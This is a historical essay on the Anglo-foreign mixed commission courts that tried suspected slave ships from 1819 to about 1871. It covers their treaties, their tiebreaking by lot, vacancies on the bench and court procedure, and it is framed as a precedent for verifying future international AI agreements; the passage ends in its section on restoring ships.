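# The mixed commission courts for slave-trade cases, and their use as a precedent for verifying AI agreements

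## Why Britain needed other states' consent, and the courts it obtained

The mixed courts were small tribunals that Britain ran jointly with other states, from 1819 until about 1871, to judge ships seized on suspicion of slave trading. Each court rested on a treaty between Britain and one other state, at first Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands, then Brazil, and much later the United States. The treaties use "mixed commission" and "mixed court of justice" to mean the same thing. A British judge and a judge from the partner state sat together and decided whether the seizure had been lawful. Their decision determined who kept the ship and whether the Africans aboard went free.

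The courts are also relevant to artificial intelligence. If states ever agree to limit what they do with AI, each will want a way to check that the others are complying, which arms controllers call verification, and somebody will have to decide when one state accuses another of a breach. Britain and its partners had to settle both matters for their ban on the slave trade, which was profitable and mostly hidden. The comparison is limited to the institutions that checked the ban and does not liken AI systems to enslaved people.

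### The 1807 ban and the war with France

In March 1807 Parliament passed the Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. From 1 May it barred British subjects from the trade and banned the import of captives into British possessions, though slavery itself stayed lawful in the colonies until 1833. Martinez (2008), in *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*, cites figures that put the British share of captives transported between 1791 and 1805 at 52 per cent. If other nations took over that share, the Act would achieve little for Africans, and rival sugar colonies would go on receiving captives while the British ones could not. The West Indian planters, who had fought the Act hardest, soon wanted the navy to stop other nations' slave trade too.

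While Britain was at war with France, the law of nations, as people then called international law, let its navy stop ships on the high seas, including neutral ones, to look for enemy vessels, contraband and blockade-runners. British officers used that right to look for slavers as well. The captor (the warship that made the seizure, or its commander) took the ship to a vice-admiralty court, a British colonial court for maritime cases with no foreign judge. If the court found the seizure lawful, it pronounced condemnation: the owner forfeited the ship, and the captor's officers and crew shared the proceeds as prize money. The captives became free, though the 1807 Act let the Crown enlist them in its forces or bind them as apprentices for up to fourteen years. The opposite judgment, restoration, returned the ship to the claimant, the person asking for it back.

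The leading case was *The Amedie*. In 1808 a British warship seized this American-flagged ship on its way from Africa to Cuba with 105 captives, and the vice-admiralty court on Tortola condemned it. The appeal court in London upheld the sentence in 1810. The judges conceded that Britain could not legislate for other countries and that no treaty or custom banned the trade everywhere. But because Parliament had declared the trade contrary to justice and humanity, they thought they could presume it unlawful and put the burden on the claimant to prove that his own country's law allowed it. An American owner could not prove this, because Congress had banned the trade too.

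British vice-admiralty courts tried 27 of the known slaving voyages that set out in 1810, or 17 per cent, according to figures Martinez draws from the database of slave voyages compiled by David Eltis and colleagues. The share was 20 per cent for voyages that set out in 1814, 14 per cent for 1816 and 2 per cent for 1817.

### Peace, and the judgment in *Le Louis*

The drop has a legal explanation. States had the right to search neutral ships only while at war, so Britain lost that right when the fighting ended in 1815. In peacetime, piracy was the only settled ground for stopping a foreign ship without its government's consent.

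Foreign owners had been protesting for some time. Helfman (2006), in *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone*, follows the case of the *Juan*, a Spanish ship that left Havana in January 1813. Its owner heard nothing for months, until a traveller told him that an armed vessel under English colours had taken it to Freetown, in the British colony of Sierra Leone. The authorities there held the ship's master for almost a year. Owners had twelve months and a day to appeal, which could run out before they knew there was anything to appeal. The Havana merchants therefore hired an agent in London, William Page, to press their claims with the government. Helfman, relying on Page's memorial of June 1815, says that over two hundred Spanish ships were condemned at Freetown. That number looks high, because Martinez's figures for all flags and all British vice-admiralty courts add up to 150 for voyages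 that set out between 1806 and 1815. Page was also seeking compensation, which gave him a reason to overstate the number.

In October 1815 Christopher Robinson, an admiralty lawyer, advised the foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, that no English court had ever recognised a principle that allowed cruisers to seize genuinely Spanish property for being in the slave trade. According to Martinez, the British government acknowledged in July 1816 that its peacetime searches were illegal.

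The High Court of Admiralty decided *Le Louis* on 15 December 1817. The facts in the law report strongly favoured the captor. A French ship had left Martinique for Africa in January 1816. In March the British cutter *Queen Charlotte* caught it off Cape Mesurado, and the French crew fought, killing eight of the cutter's men and wounding twelve. There were no captives aboard yet, but the captor alleged that the ship had bargained for twelve, and it carried irons, slave platforms and a large supply of water and beans. The court at Freetown condemned the ship, and its owners appealed.

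Counsel for the Crown relied on *The Amedie*. France's foreign minister had announced the abolition of the trade in July 1815, and France had promised Britain in the peace treaty that November to abolish it. Counsel argued that the claimants therefore had to prove that French law still permitted the trade, and that they could not do so. The master admitted that he had heard of the prohibition. Counsel added that men who came to court "with hands stained with blood" had no right to ask for their property back.

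The judge, Sir William Scott, accepted that French law prohibited the trade but ruled for the owners. He reasoned that all states have an equal right to sail the high seas undisturbed, so outside war nobody may stop a foreign ship there unless it is a pirate or a treaty gives permission. He found that the slave trade was not piracy under the general law of nations, and that the 1815 treaty, in which France agreed to a ban, did not give British officers any right to search French ships. Without that right they could not lawfully seize a ship, whatever they found on board. Helfman quotes Scott's warning against preventing "a suspected injustice towards another by committing an actual injustice of your own".

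The limits of the French treaty matter most for what came after. France had banned the slave trade and had promised Britain the ban in writing, but Britain still could not inspect French ships. Letting a foreign state check compliance is a separate concession from agreeing to a ban, and Britain had obtained only the ban.

Britain signed its search treaties with Portugal and Spain in July and September 1817, some months before Scott gave judgment in *Le Louis*, so the ruling can't have prompted those negotiations. Officials had expected it and were already buying the consent Scott would say they needed. His ruling ended for good the alternative of searching foreign ships in peacetime without that consent.

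### What the partners agreed to, and the price

British ministers were negotiating under pressure at home. The first peace with France, in May 1814, had let the French resume slave trading for five years, and more than 750,000 people, in a country of about twelve million, signed petitions against it. Castlereagh had little enthusiasm for the cause, remarking in private that "morals were never well taught by the sword," but he now needed results. In August 1814 he told the Duke of Wellington, then in Paris, to seek immediate abolition and a mutual right of search, which would allow each state's warships, by treaty, to stop and search the other's merchant ships in peacetime.

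He expected the French to dislike it, so he had a concession in mind. The British would catch the ships, but the courts of each ship's own country would decide whether to condemn it. France refused, and later also refused a cash payment and a West Indian island. British officials in Sierra Leone, asked for their views in 1817, also thought a search scheme would be "less liable to objection" if the captor's own courts did not pass sentence. They mentioned two alternatives, the courts of the ship's own country and a tribunal specially appointed for the purpose. The joint court was thus introduced to make the searches tolerable. Other governments had reason to want one, because many suspected that Britain cared less about Africans than about dominating everyone's commerce, and a British judge sitting alone would have confirmed that suspicion.

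Portugal came first, because it depended on Britain for money and military support. In a convention of 21 January 1815, Britain promised £300,000 as compensation for Portuguese ships that its courts had wrongly condemned. In a treaty signed the next day, Britain cancelled what Portugal still owed on a £600,000 loan, and Portugal banned the slave trade north of the equator. The ban did not affect most of the Portuguese trade, which went to Brazil, south of the equator. The convention of 28 July 1817 added the right of search and the mixed courts. It kept the same geographical limit and confirmed that Portuguese ships could not supply slaves to other nations' possessions. Britain had apparently never paid the £300,000, and now promised to pay it in two instalments, with interest.

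Spain held out longer. In 1814 it turned down a loan of ten million Spanish dollars in return for immediate abolition, then offered to ban the trade everywhere except between the equator and ten degrees north. Britain would accept only a complete ban. In the treaty of 23 September 1817, Spain banned the trade on the African coast north of the equator upon ratification, and everywhere from 30 May 1820, with time allowed in each case for voyages already under way. Britain paid Spain £400,000, and a writer in *The Times* questioned why England should pay anyone to be humane. The money was partly for ships Britain had seized during the war and partly for the losses that abolition would bring.

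The Dutch asked for no money. They had prohibited the trade in June 1814 and confirmed it by treaty that August, so the treaty of 4 May 1818 only had to add searches and courts to a ban that already covered everything. (Martinez's text dates it once to 1817, but her own citation has the right year.)

Brazil consented in return for recognition of its independence. It had broken away from Portugal in 1822, and in 1823, as Bethell (1966) notes in *The Mixed Commissions for the Suppression of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, its government agreed to abide by the Portuguese treaties of 1815 and 1817. Britain then mediated the 1825 settlement in which Portugal accepted Brazilian independence. As a condition of its help, Britain required Brazil to commit to ending the slave trade. Brazil did so in the treaty of 23 November 1826, which made the trade illegal for Brazilian subjects from 13 March 1830,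 three years after the exchange of ratifications. Brazil's emperor supported the treaty, but many of his subjects did not.

Martinez admits that it is not entirely clear what induced the three European partners to agree, or whether they understood how unusual the scheme was. She thinks the payments moved Spain and Portugal, but notes that the sums were far smaller than what a real end to the trade would cost them. Helfman gives more weight to the seizures. On her account, the Freetown court and the navy forced the slaving powers to negotiate by condemning so many foreign ships. The two explanations are compatible, because the seizures left Spain and Portugal with claims for compensation, and settling those claims gave Britain a respectable way to pay them. The effects of the payments and the seizures are hard to separate, since Britain never paid a major slaving power without first seizing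 its ships. Britain paid before anybody knew whether the partners would enforce the treaties, and its diplomats were still reminding Portugal of the payment in 1839.

### Courts for cases that had not happened yet

Commissions with members from two countries were familiar by 1817. The Jay Treaty of 1794 between Britain and the United States had set up arbitral commissions to settle claims from the American Revolutionary War, and the 1815 peace with France provided for others to settle claims from the Napoleonic Wars. The British reused this design in the slave-trade treaties, and Castlereagh observed in 1818 that the treaties' arrangement of judges and arbitrators resembled the one already in force with France for private claims.

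All those earlier bodies dealt with past events, as did a commission that Britain and Portugal created alongside the mixed courts. It sat in London from 1819 to 1824 to compensate the owners of Portuguese slave ships wrongly captured during the war. A commission of that kind has a fixed list of injuries to consider, so both governments can roughly estimate the compensation due before they sign. The mixed courts had prospective jurisdiction, which meant that Spain and Portugal bound themselves to accept judgments, without appeal, on ships that had not yet sailed, for as long as the treaty lasted.

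Each treaty provided for two courts, one in a British possession and one in a possession of the partner. Each state appointed a commissary judge and an arbitrator to each court, and if the judges disagreed, one of the two arbitrators, chosen by lot, settled the case. The first treaties covered only ships with captives aboard. Later ones added an equipment clause, which allowed the courts to condemn a ship fitted out for slaving even if it carried no captives.

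Britain had earlier supported a broader arrangement. At the Congress of Vienna, the peace conference of 1814–15, it backed a permanent international commission on the slave trade, but had not worked out what powers the commission would have. Russia, Austria and Prussia were agreeable, but they had no significant maritime empires and little to lose. France, Spain and Portugal were as unwilling as they had been in separate talks. On 8 February 1815 the congress issued a declaration that condemned the trade but let each power choose when to end it.

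When the powers met again at Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818, Russia proposed a permanent body with a directing council, a judicial system and, in the most ambitious version, an international naval force entitled to search ships under every flag. This time Britain drew back, doubting in a memorandum that anyone could found "so novel and so complicated a system" or keep it going. Martinez suspects that France's refusal to accept even mixed courts contributed to Britain's reluctance. The British thought it might be easier for states to treat slave traders as pirates and try them in national courts. This is slightly at odds with the account given by the research project Securing Europe, in which official rhetoric stopped linking slave trading to piracy after *Le Louis*. Most likely, Britain stopped asserting the link on its own authority and hoped that other states would agree to it.

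By then Britain already had its three treaties. A bilateral treaty needed only one other signature, and Britain could adjust the terms and the price for each partner. But the resulting system had gaps. France never joined the mixed courts. In the early 1830s it agreed to let its ships be searched, but its own judges would try any that were captured, much as Castlereagh had once proposed. The United States did not join until 1862.

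The resulting courts are listed below. The later closing dates follow Bethell, who shows that several courts gradually fell out of use rather than closing. The surviving Spanish and Dutch courts had stopped functioning by about 1871 but were not formally dissolved until later in the century.

| Partner | Seat | Treaty | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Freetown | 1817 | 1819–1839 |
| Portugal, then Brazil | Rio de Janeiro | 1817, 1826 | 1819–1845 |
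| Spain | Freetown | 1817 | 1819–c. 1871 |
| Spain | Havana | 1817 | 1819–c. 1871 |
| Netherlands | Freetown | 1818 | 1819–c. 1871 at the latest |
| Netherlands | Suriname | 1818 | 1819–c. 1871 at the latest |
| Brazil | Freetown | 1826 | c. 1828–1845 |
| Portugal | Luanda (Angola) and Cape Town | 1842 | c. 1844–1870 |
| Portugal | Boa Vista (Cape Verde) and Spanish Town (Jamaica) | 1842 | c. 1844–1851 |
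| United States | Freetown, Cape Town and New York | 1862 | 1862–1870 |

Between 1839 and 1841, Argentina, Chile, Uruguay, Bolivia and Ecuador also signed treaties that provided for mixed courts at Freetown, but none of them had a commissioner there. Sweden granted Britain a right of search in 1824, but there was no court because, according to Bethell, slavers no longer sailed under the Swedish flag.

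## Filling the bench and breaking ties

The mixed courts' judgments were normally final, so much depended on who the judges were and what happened when they disagreed. Britain put almost the same rules into each treaty, so the Spanish one, whose full text appears in *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, is a fair guide to the rest.

### Two judges, two arbitrators and a lot

Besides the judge and arbitrator from each state, every court had a registrar, who kept its records. The government on whose territory the court sat appointed him. The judges and arbitrators swore before the chief local magistrate to favour neither claimants nor captors, and nobody on the court could take a fee from the parties.

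The two judges heard the case first. They drew lots for an arbitrator if they disagreed about whether the seizure was lawful, about compensation, or about anything else arising under the treaty. The arbitrator read the papers and discussed the case with both judges, and the three then decided it by majority. A ship forfeited its daily payment for delay if its captain's own misconduct had misled the captor, but only if both judges thought this proved, and the regulations gave the arbitrator no say in that finding.

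Anyone who believed a court had done him an "evident injustice" could complain to his own government, and the two governments could then discuss removing the officials concerned. Removing them did not reopen the case.

The Prince Regent signed the first British appointments on 20 February 1819. According to *Legislation on the slave trade*, he made Thomas Gregory judge at Freetown, Edward Fitzgerald arbitrator and Daniel Molloy Hamilton registrar. All three held the same posts in both the Portuguese and the Spanish court, while Spain and Portugal each had to send two men of their own. The pay was generous because London expected Freetown to handle most of the captured ships. Bethell gives the judge's salary as £3,000 a year, while the colony's governor earned £2,000. The arbitrator received £2,000 and the registrar £1,000, and each could retire on a pension after six years. The British judge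 at Rio earned half as much as the one at Freetown.

### The case for a lot

The American treaty of 1862 used the same device. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the United States federal courts, calls it an "unusual tiebreaking system". The governments could have used a more familiar method, either appointing a third judge from a neutral country or giving a casting vote to the state that hosted the court. The treaty gives no reason for their choice, but the parties' situation suggests some.

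Two governments that want a neutral judge must first agree on one. In 1817 many of the states with ships and colonies had slave-trading interests themselves, and the others had little reason to keep an official at Freetown. A permanent umpire also becomes predictable, because once he has ruled on a disputed point, both governments know which of them will keep losing on it. Spain and Portugal were committing themselves before anyone knew what those points would be. With the arbitrator chosen by lot, a government whose arbitrator sided with its judge could expect to win about half of the disputed cases, whatever the dispute was about.

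If the host country had held the casting vote, Freetown would again have been a British court in every contested case, and foreign owners had spent years protesting about British judges there. Captors had instructions to take a ship to the nearer of the two courts, or to the one they thought they could reach soonest. British warships made most of the captures, many of them off West Africa, so Britain would have had the deciding vote on most of the ships it seized.

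The lot's serious defect was that it took no account of the merits. A judge who dissented for no good reason had the same chance of drawing his compatriot as arbitrator as one with a strong case, and a court could condemn one ship and release an identical one in the same month. A neutral umpire would usually have rejected a baseless dissent. The only safeguard was the arbitrator's duty to read the papers and consult both judges, which helped only if he was willing to vote against his own countryman. Nelson (2015), in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World*, writes that contested decisions at Havana and Rio "were sometimes literally made on the toss of a coin".

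Governments nevertheless kept drawing lots. The regulations that Britain and Portugal agreed in 1842, printed in The Gazette, expressly extended the practice to disagreements over procedure.

### What happened in 109 cases

In April 1847, two years after the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown closed, the British commissioners there sent London a list of every ship it had tried. Martinez counts 109 cases. British officials decided 81 of them with no Brazilian judge present. In the other 28, the two judges agreed 18 times and disagreed 10 times. In every disagreement, the British judge voted to condemn and the Brazilian to acquit, and the arbitrator who broke the tie voted with the judge from his own country.

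This was very unlikely to be an accident. If both arbitrators had looked only at the evidence and would have reached the same answer, the lot would have picked a compatriot of the winning judge about half the time. The chance of it picking one in all ten cases is 1 in 1,024, provided that both names were in every draw. Later cases elsewhere fit the pattern. In 1864 a British arbitrator's vote condemned the *America*, the last ship to come before a mixed court at Freetown. In 1866 a Portuguese arbitrator's decision at Luanda acquitted the *Dahomey*, the last ship to come before any mixed court.

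In a split case, the British and Brazilian arbitrators each have an even chance of being selected. If the British arbitrator would vote to condemn with probability *a* and the Brazilian with probability *b*, the chance of condemnation is (*a* + *b*)/2. If the British arbitrator always condemns and the Brazilian never does, that chance is one half.

A Brazilian judge who wanted to protect slave ships could therefore have dissented every time and expected to save half of them. The table shows the hypothetical results of that strategy. Only the numbers of cases and dissents in its first row are actual figures. The calculations assume that arbitrators always voted by nation, that the judges condemned the ship whenever they agreed, and that the British officials sitting alone condemned every ship.

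| Brazilian judge's conduct | Split cases | Ships expected to escape condemnation |
|---|---|---|
| Sits in 28 cases, dissents in 10 (as happened) | 10 | 5 |
| Sits in 28 cases, dissents in all | 28 | 14 |
| Sits in all 109, dissents at the same rate as before | about 39 | about 19 |
| Sits in all 109, dissents in all | 109 | 54 or 55 |

Vacancies on the bench affected the outcomes more than the judges' votes did. If the Brazilian judge had dissented in all 28 cases he heard, the court would still have condemned about 14 of those ships and released about 14, and the other 81 cases would have gone exactly as they did. If he had sat in all 109 cases and dissented at the same rate as before, he could have expected to save about 19 ships.

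The 81 cases were probably not much like the 28, however. During Brazil's longest absence, from early 1837 to January 1842, British judges began condemning Brazilian ships that had no captives aboard, which Brazil thought the treaty did not allow. A Brazilian judge would probably have dissented more often in those years, so the third row probably understates what Brazil lost by staying away.

### Empty seats

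Disease caused many of the vacancies. Bethell lists four British officials who died between 1826 and 1865, two of them in the second half of 1826. The partners' officials fell ill too. A Brazilian judge who had served at Freetown for six years died in 1834, and Brazil took about six months to appoint another.

Martinez says that Britain promptly replaced officials who died and that many other governments did not. The Spanish treaty shows that the difference came partly from the rules. When a British seat fell vacant at Freetown, the governor of the colony took it, and if he could not, the chief magistrate or the colonial secretary did. In 1834 the lieutenant-governor died while standing in for a British judge on sick leave, and the colonial secretary became both acting governor and acting judge. Spain could fill its seats at Havana just as quickly, but it had nobody to call on at Freetown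 and had to send a replacement. The rule treated both countries alike, but in practice it favoured Britain because most of the ships went to Freetown.

The treaty also required the court's remaining members to carry on while a visiting state's seat was empty. If it had required both judges to be present, either government could have stopped the court by not sending anyone. To make up for the missing judge, the treaty relaxed the ban on appeals. If a Spanish judge or arbitrator died at Freetown, the parties could appeal to the court at Havana, and if a British one died at Havana, they could appeal to Freetown.

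That right of appeal was temporary. Ships brought to Freetown lost it if Spain had not filled its place there within twelve months, and the limit for a British vacancy at Havana was seven months. A government that left its seat empty past the limit therefore lost the appeal as well as its vote. Without a limit, Spain might have done better to leave the Freetown seat empty, because owners could then have taken their cases from a British bench to a court on Spanish soil.

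The text of 1817 provided only for death, and officials were also away through illness or on leave. After some confusion, George Canning, the foreign secretary, wrote to the commissioners at Freetown in November 1822, and the governments generally came to accept that a court should proceed with whoever was present. An additional article signed with Spain that December applied the rule on deaths to illness, other unavoidable absence and authorised leave. (The copyist cited the wrong article of the regulations, and the two governments had to sign a correction in 1824.)

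An empty arbitrator's seat could matter even when both judges were present. If the judges disagreed and only the British arbitrator was available, there was presumably no drawing of lots. If he then sided with his own country's judge, as arbitrators usually did, Britain would have won a case that should have depended on the draw.

Britain left some of its own seats empty once few cases came in. According to Bethell, it appointed no arbitrator at Havana after 1847 and no judge after 1855, leaving the consul-general to act if a case arose. At Freetown it had no commissary judge between 1848 and 1859.

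### The people on the bench

The British commissioners did not usually have legal training, according to the Foreign Office's historians in *Slavery in Diplomacy*. Freetown was a partial exception. Hamilton, the first registrar, had been the colony's chief justice and its King's Advocate (the Crown's lawyer there), and two later judges had held one of those posts. Officials there also rose through the court, as William Smith did when he became registrar in 1825, arbitrator in 1826 and judge in 1832. A British arbitrator was thus often a colleague of the judge whose vote he had to weigh, and might hope to succeed him. This may help to explain why arbitrators so seldom sided against their own country's judge.

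At Havana, Spain drew its judges from the planter elite. Its first arbitrator was Francisco de Arango y Parreño, whom Nelson describes as perhaps responsible for the extent of Cuba's dependence on the slave trade. No case came up in his time. Nelson thinks his successor, Claudio Martínez de Pinillos, was if anything friendlier to the traders. The next two judges, the Count of Fernandina and the Marquis de las Delicias, owed their fortunes to slave-grown sugar. Still, British officials praised one long-serving Spanish judge at Havana, and Martinez thinks many of the foreign judges did their work honestly, if without great zeal.

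Britain complained that the Brazilian judge at Freetown, Joaquim Feliciano Gomez, was associating with slave traders. Brazil promptly removed him, as a British diplomat described in a letter of February 1839. The complaints procedure had worked, but Brazil did not then send a replacement. By Bethell's dates, it had no representative at Freetown from July 1838 until October 1841. That left British officials trying ships alone, which Brazil would hardly have wanted. At Luanda in 1844 and 1845, the Portuguese judges were notorious for taking part in the slave trade themselves.

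British officials had similar failings. Nelson names James Kennedy, Campbell Dalrymple and R. B. Jackson as commissioners who owned slaves. In Rio, George Jackson hired Africans whom the court had freed, and people suspected him of taking bribes. One critic complained that a British judge at Havana spent all his time studying birds, and that his colleague was "too simple to do good, and too innocent to do harm".

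Much of what historians know about the foreign judges comes from letters that British commissioners wrote to London. Brito (2023), in *Seeking Capture, Resisting Seizure*, warns that many studies of the campaign either assume the British position or concentrate on British efforts. The removal of Gomez and the dates of the vacancies are documented, but when a British official called a colleague obstructive, the colleague may only have read the treaty differently.

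### Instructions from home

In 1819 Castlereagh told the British commissioners to combine "a fair and conscientious zeal for the prevention of the illegal traffic" with strict justice to the parties. These aims could conflict, and the Foreign Office supervised the commissioners' work closely. It supplied the wording of oaths, affidavits and judgments, and in 1837 it rebuked the officials at Freetown for not using black ink. In 1839 Viscount Palmerston, then foreign secretary, asked the commissioners at Rio for a full translation of every deposition and a statement of each member's argument, so that the government could judge the merits of each case for itself.

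The British government sometimes told its judges that they had got the law wrong. In October 1834 Palmerston wrote that the court at Rio should not have released a ship called the *Maria da Gloria*, and set out the rule on nationality that the commissioners were to follow in future. The British judges also asked London for legal advice while disputes were still before them, and received opinions from the Crown's lawyers. The government whose navy had seized the ship was then advising one of the judges on whether the seizure was lawful. Britain's treaty partners instructed their judges too. Brazil, for example, told its commissioners to object to the seizure of ships with no captives aboard.

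The British commissioners also gathered intelligence. Those at Havana reported ships that had left for Africa fitted out for slaving, and the Foreign Office passed the reports to Freetown, where the court might later try the same ships. Martinez accepts that the judges were not independent in the modern sense. *Slavery in Diplomacy* calls the arrangement "a unique experiment in judicial diplomacy".

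Even under this much direction, officials did not always vote for their own side. The judges of the Anglo-Brazilian court at Freetown agreed in 18 of the 28 cases they heard together. In January 1839, the British commissioners at Rio reported that the Brazilian judge had joined in a condemnation "without any difficulty". In June 1841, the British judge there ruled against the captor, agreeing with his Brazilian colleague that the court had no jurisdiction over a ship captured in a territorial creek. British officials at Freetown had also ruled against a captor in March 1834, when they felt "reluctantly compelled" to restore the *Maria da Gloria* because the captor had seized it south of the equator.

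Arbitrators also voted against their own country's side, though less often. In October 1840 the commissioners at Rio reported a case in which the British arbitrator had sided with the Brazilian judge. If British arbitrators had done this in one of every ten split cases they decided, and Brazilian arbitrators never had, the chance of condemnation in a split case would have been 45 per cent instead of 50.

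## Taking a captured ship from search to sentence

Every case began with a naval officer deciding whether to stop a ship. Under the Spanish treaty of 1817, he could do so only from a navy vessel carrying special instructions, written in English and Spanish and signed by his country's naval minister. Neither government could change the instructions without the other's consent. If the officer broke them, the court might have to release a ship that everyone knew was a slaver.

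### Stopping and searching

An officer could stop a merchant ship of either country if he had reasonable grounds to suspect that it carried captives, but he could detain it only if he found some. The instructions, reproduced in *Treaty concerning the slave trade*, did not let him count black sailors or servants as captives. He also could not seize a ship merely for carrying more captives than its passport allowed, an offence the treaty left to the Spanish courts.

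British crews could therefore spend days off the African coast waiting for a slaver to load. As Brito explains in the chapter *Weaponising Treaties*, most slavers sailed in the evening, when British sailors preferred to keep away from the shore because they thought they were most likely to fall ill there after dark. The slavers usually got out of sight.

While Spain still allowed the trade south of the equator, the place of capture also determined who had to prove the case. If a warship detained a ship north of the equator with captives aboard, those defending the ship had to prove that its voyage was lawful. South of the equator, an officer could seize a ship only if the chase had begun north of it, and the captor then had to prove that the voyage was unlawful.

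Only an officer of at least lieutenant's rank could lead a British search, and he had to conduct it "in the most mild manner". In 1844 the Admiralty issued a 556-page handbook, compiled by Captain Joseph Denman, that set out the visit in detail. The officer signalled that he meant to board, crossed in a boat flying the British flag and took a second man as a witness. He began with the ship's papers and some "courteous inquiries", which might make a search unnecessary. If he found no grounds for seizure, he had to put back everything he had moved. He also had to ask the master whether he wanted the visit entered in the ship's log and whether he had any complaint, and to write down any complaint he made.

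### The voyage to court

An officer who did find captives had to fill out forms, supplied by the Foreign Office in 1819, before the ship went anywhere. One recorded the state of the ship at capture, including its guns, its crew, and whether it was seaworthy and had enough water and food to reach port. A table divided the captives into men, women, boys and girls, and into healthy and sick. The form also had room to note papers destroyed or objects thrown overboard. The court could use this record to tell whether anything had changed since the capture. The master received a signed certificate listing the papers taken from him and the number of captives found.

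The captor then put a junior officer and a small prize crew aboard to sail the ship to a court. The master, at least part of his own crew, and the captives stayed on the ship. According to the treaty, the captives were kept aboard so that the owners could more easily recover their losses if the court ruled against the captor. The captor could land captives early if they were ill or the voyage was long, but he did so on his own responsibility and had to certify in writing that it was necessary.

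Some officers tried to help the captives. Martinez describes captors sending their surgeons across or taking sick captives onto their own ships. One commander moved 200 children off a ship that held 560 people. Most of the children had dysentery, and some had been born on board. As a young lieutenant, Denman commanded a prize crew and spent four months on a captured slaver, sailing first to Rio and then to Freetown. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had seen "the most dreadful sufferings that human beings can endure". The route and the date suggest that the slaver was the *Maria da Gloria*, which the Rio court released and the Freetown court restored in 1834.

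Captives died on almost every such voyage. Freetown's return of Portuguese ships for the second half of 1838 lists ten that arrived with captives. People had died on all ten, from two on one ship to 31 on another. According to the *Report of Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone for 1841*, which the commissioner M. L. Melville sent to London, the Freetown courts had emancipated 59,837 people since June 1819 but had registered only 52,177 of them there. Melville did not account for the other 7,660, about one in eight. Deaths before registration probably explain much of the gap, but the register would also omit captives who had escaped or whom a captor had landed elsewhere.

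### The hearing

The courts took their procedure from the High Court of Admiralty. In 1819 the Crown's lawyers wrote a 24-page guide for the commissioners under the supervision of Sir William Scott, the judge in *Le Louis*. Castlereagh also sent the guide to the partner governments.

The captor's officer first gave the registrar the ship's papers and a sworn affidavit describing the capture, with the latitude and longitude and the number of captives found alive. The court then issued a monition, a summons for anyone with an interest in the ship to explain why the judges should not condemn it. Next the registrar questioned witnesses from both ships, using a standard list of questions. He asked each man who he was, how he had come to serve on the ship, who owned it, what course it had followed, how the capture had happened, and whether anyone had destroyed or hidden papers. The treaty required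 evidence from the master and two or three other leading men. The guide recommended the mate or the boatswain, who were likely to know what the ship had been doing.

The registrar wrote a summary of the answers and passed the file to the judges, who usually had not been present for the questioning. Proctors, who were not always lawyers, argued for the captor and the claimant. The judges could recall a witness, call for more proof or send someone to inspect the ship. Otherwise they gave a brief judgment, often citing earlier decisions of the mixed courts or of the British vice-admiralty courts. In difficult cases they also had to determine the ship's nationality or infer its purpose from its fittings.

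This was fast, but it gave a good deal of influence to the registrar, whom the host government had appointed. At Freetown, a British official decided how to summarise what Spanish and Brazilian sailors had said. New Brazilian judges there questioned whether the registrar should keep taking the depositions, and the British commissioners defended the practice in January 1842. The Brazilians had a point, at least if their regulations matched the Spanish ones, which required the judges to receive depositions.

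The captives had no standing in the case, and nobody represented them. They seldom gave evidence, although they often knew where and when the traders had bought them.

A case could be simple when the ship had captives aboard. In 1841 a cruiser caught the *Formigo*, a schooner-boat belonging to the Portuguese island of São Tomé, as it returned there with captives from Cape Lopez on the African mainland. It was the only ship the Anglo-Portuguese court at Freetown tried that year, and the court condemned it. The other Freetown courts tried 21 ships in 1841 and condemned them all, but only one, a Spanish ship, had captives aboard. The Freetown courts freed 306 people that year, all of them from these two ships.

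### Twenty days

The Spanish treaty required the commissioners to rule on the legality of the capture and any compensation within twenty days of the ship's arrival, "as far as they shall find it practicable". Missing witnesses or evidence could delay the sentence to two months at most. If one of the parties asked for longer and gave security for the cost, the commissioners could allow up to four more months. Britain and Portugal kept the twenty-day target in their regulations of 1842, printed in The Gazette.

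In practice, Martinez found that cases took from a few days to several months. The Freetown court was usually the quickest. Its commissioners claimed in January 1842 that no other mixed court was more prompt, though they were judging their own work. One advantage was that British officials there often sat alone, with no foreign colleague to persuade. The court also tried far more ships than the others did, which must have made the routine familiar.

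At Rio, the British commissioners blamed some of the delay on Brazilian holidays. The Brazilian judges there also argued in 1839 that local law allowed "embargoes", a form of appeal, although the treaty permitted no appeals. Brazil's government ruled against them that April. The explanation for Havana is less clear, though judges from two governments had more to settle than British officials sitting alone.

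Delay was most dangerous when captives had to wait on the ship. In 1821 the Foreign Office told the Freetown commissioners to ask the governor for help whenever a delay in landing captives might kill them, and he often agreed. The authorities at Havana and Rio generally refused to let captives ashore because they considered them a threat to security. Spain's government thought large numbers of freed Africans in Havana would unsettle Cuba's slaves. In January 1841 the commander of HMS *Ringdove* sent Havana a captured ship whose captives were mostly emaciated children between ten and fifteen, and he begged the court in a note to take all the Africans off at once.

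Britain eventually moored its own ships, the *Romney* at Havana and the *Crescent* at Rio, to hold captives during trials. According to Nelson, the arrangement caused more resentment in Cuba than in Brazil, because black soldiers from a British West India regiment served on the *Romney*.

### What condemnation brought

After condemning a ship, the court sold it and its goods at public auction, and the two governments divided the proceeds. Some of the money went towards the courts' expenses. Britain passed its share to the captors, who also received a bounty from the Treasury for each person freed.

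Parliament reduced the bounty twice. The 1807 Act had offered £60 for a man, £30 for a woman and £10 for a child. An Act of 1824 made it £10 for anyone, and in 1830 the rate fell to £5 for each person alive. Once treaties allowed the seizure of slave ships with no captives aboard, Britain also paid £4 per ton for those. The sums could still be large. Between 1839 and 1843, one especially successful ship earned its commander £2,628 and the flag officer above him £1,359, while other members of the crew shared just over £2,000. Nobody was paid until the sentence, and officers then had to hire agents to get the money from the Admiralty's paymasters.

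The captives received certificates of freedom, and an official recorded each person in a register. *The Juan Francisco Cascales' Registers of Liberated Africans*, a conference paper on the secretary who compiled most of the Havana registers, counts 42 registers for 1824 to 1841, listing 10,391 people. The entries give each person's name, age, sex, height, African "nation" and physical description, and identify the African-born interpreter who helped.

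People freed by the courts usually ended up in forced labour, because the treaty handed them to the host government "to be employed as servants or free labourers". Nelson says apprenticeships lasted at least five to seven years in Cuba and fourteen in Brazil, and often much longer. At Freetown the choices were an apprenticeship in the West Indies, service with black soldiers or a quarter of an acre to farm. Some of those who stayed were enslaved again.

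### What restoration could cost

If the court restored the ship, the owner could take back the captives, resume the voyage and claim damages. The captor was personally liable for the damages, and his government was liable if he did not pay. Each government had promised to settle awards within a year.

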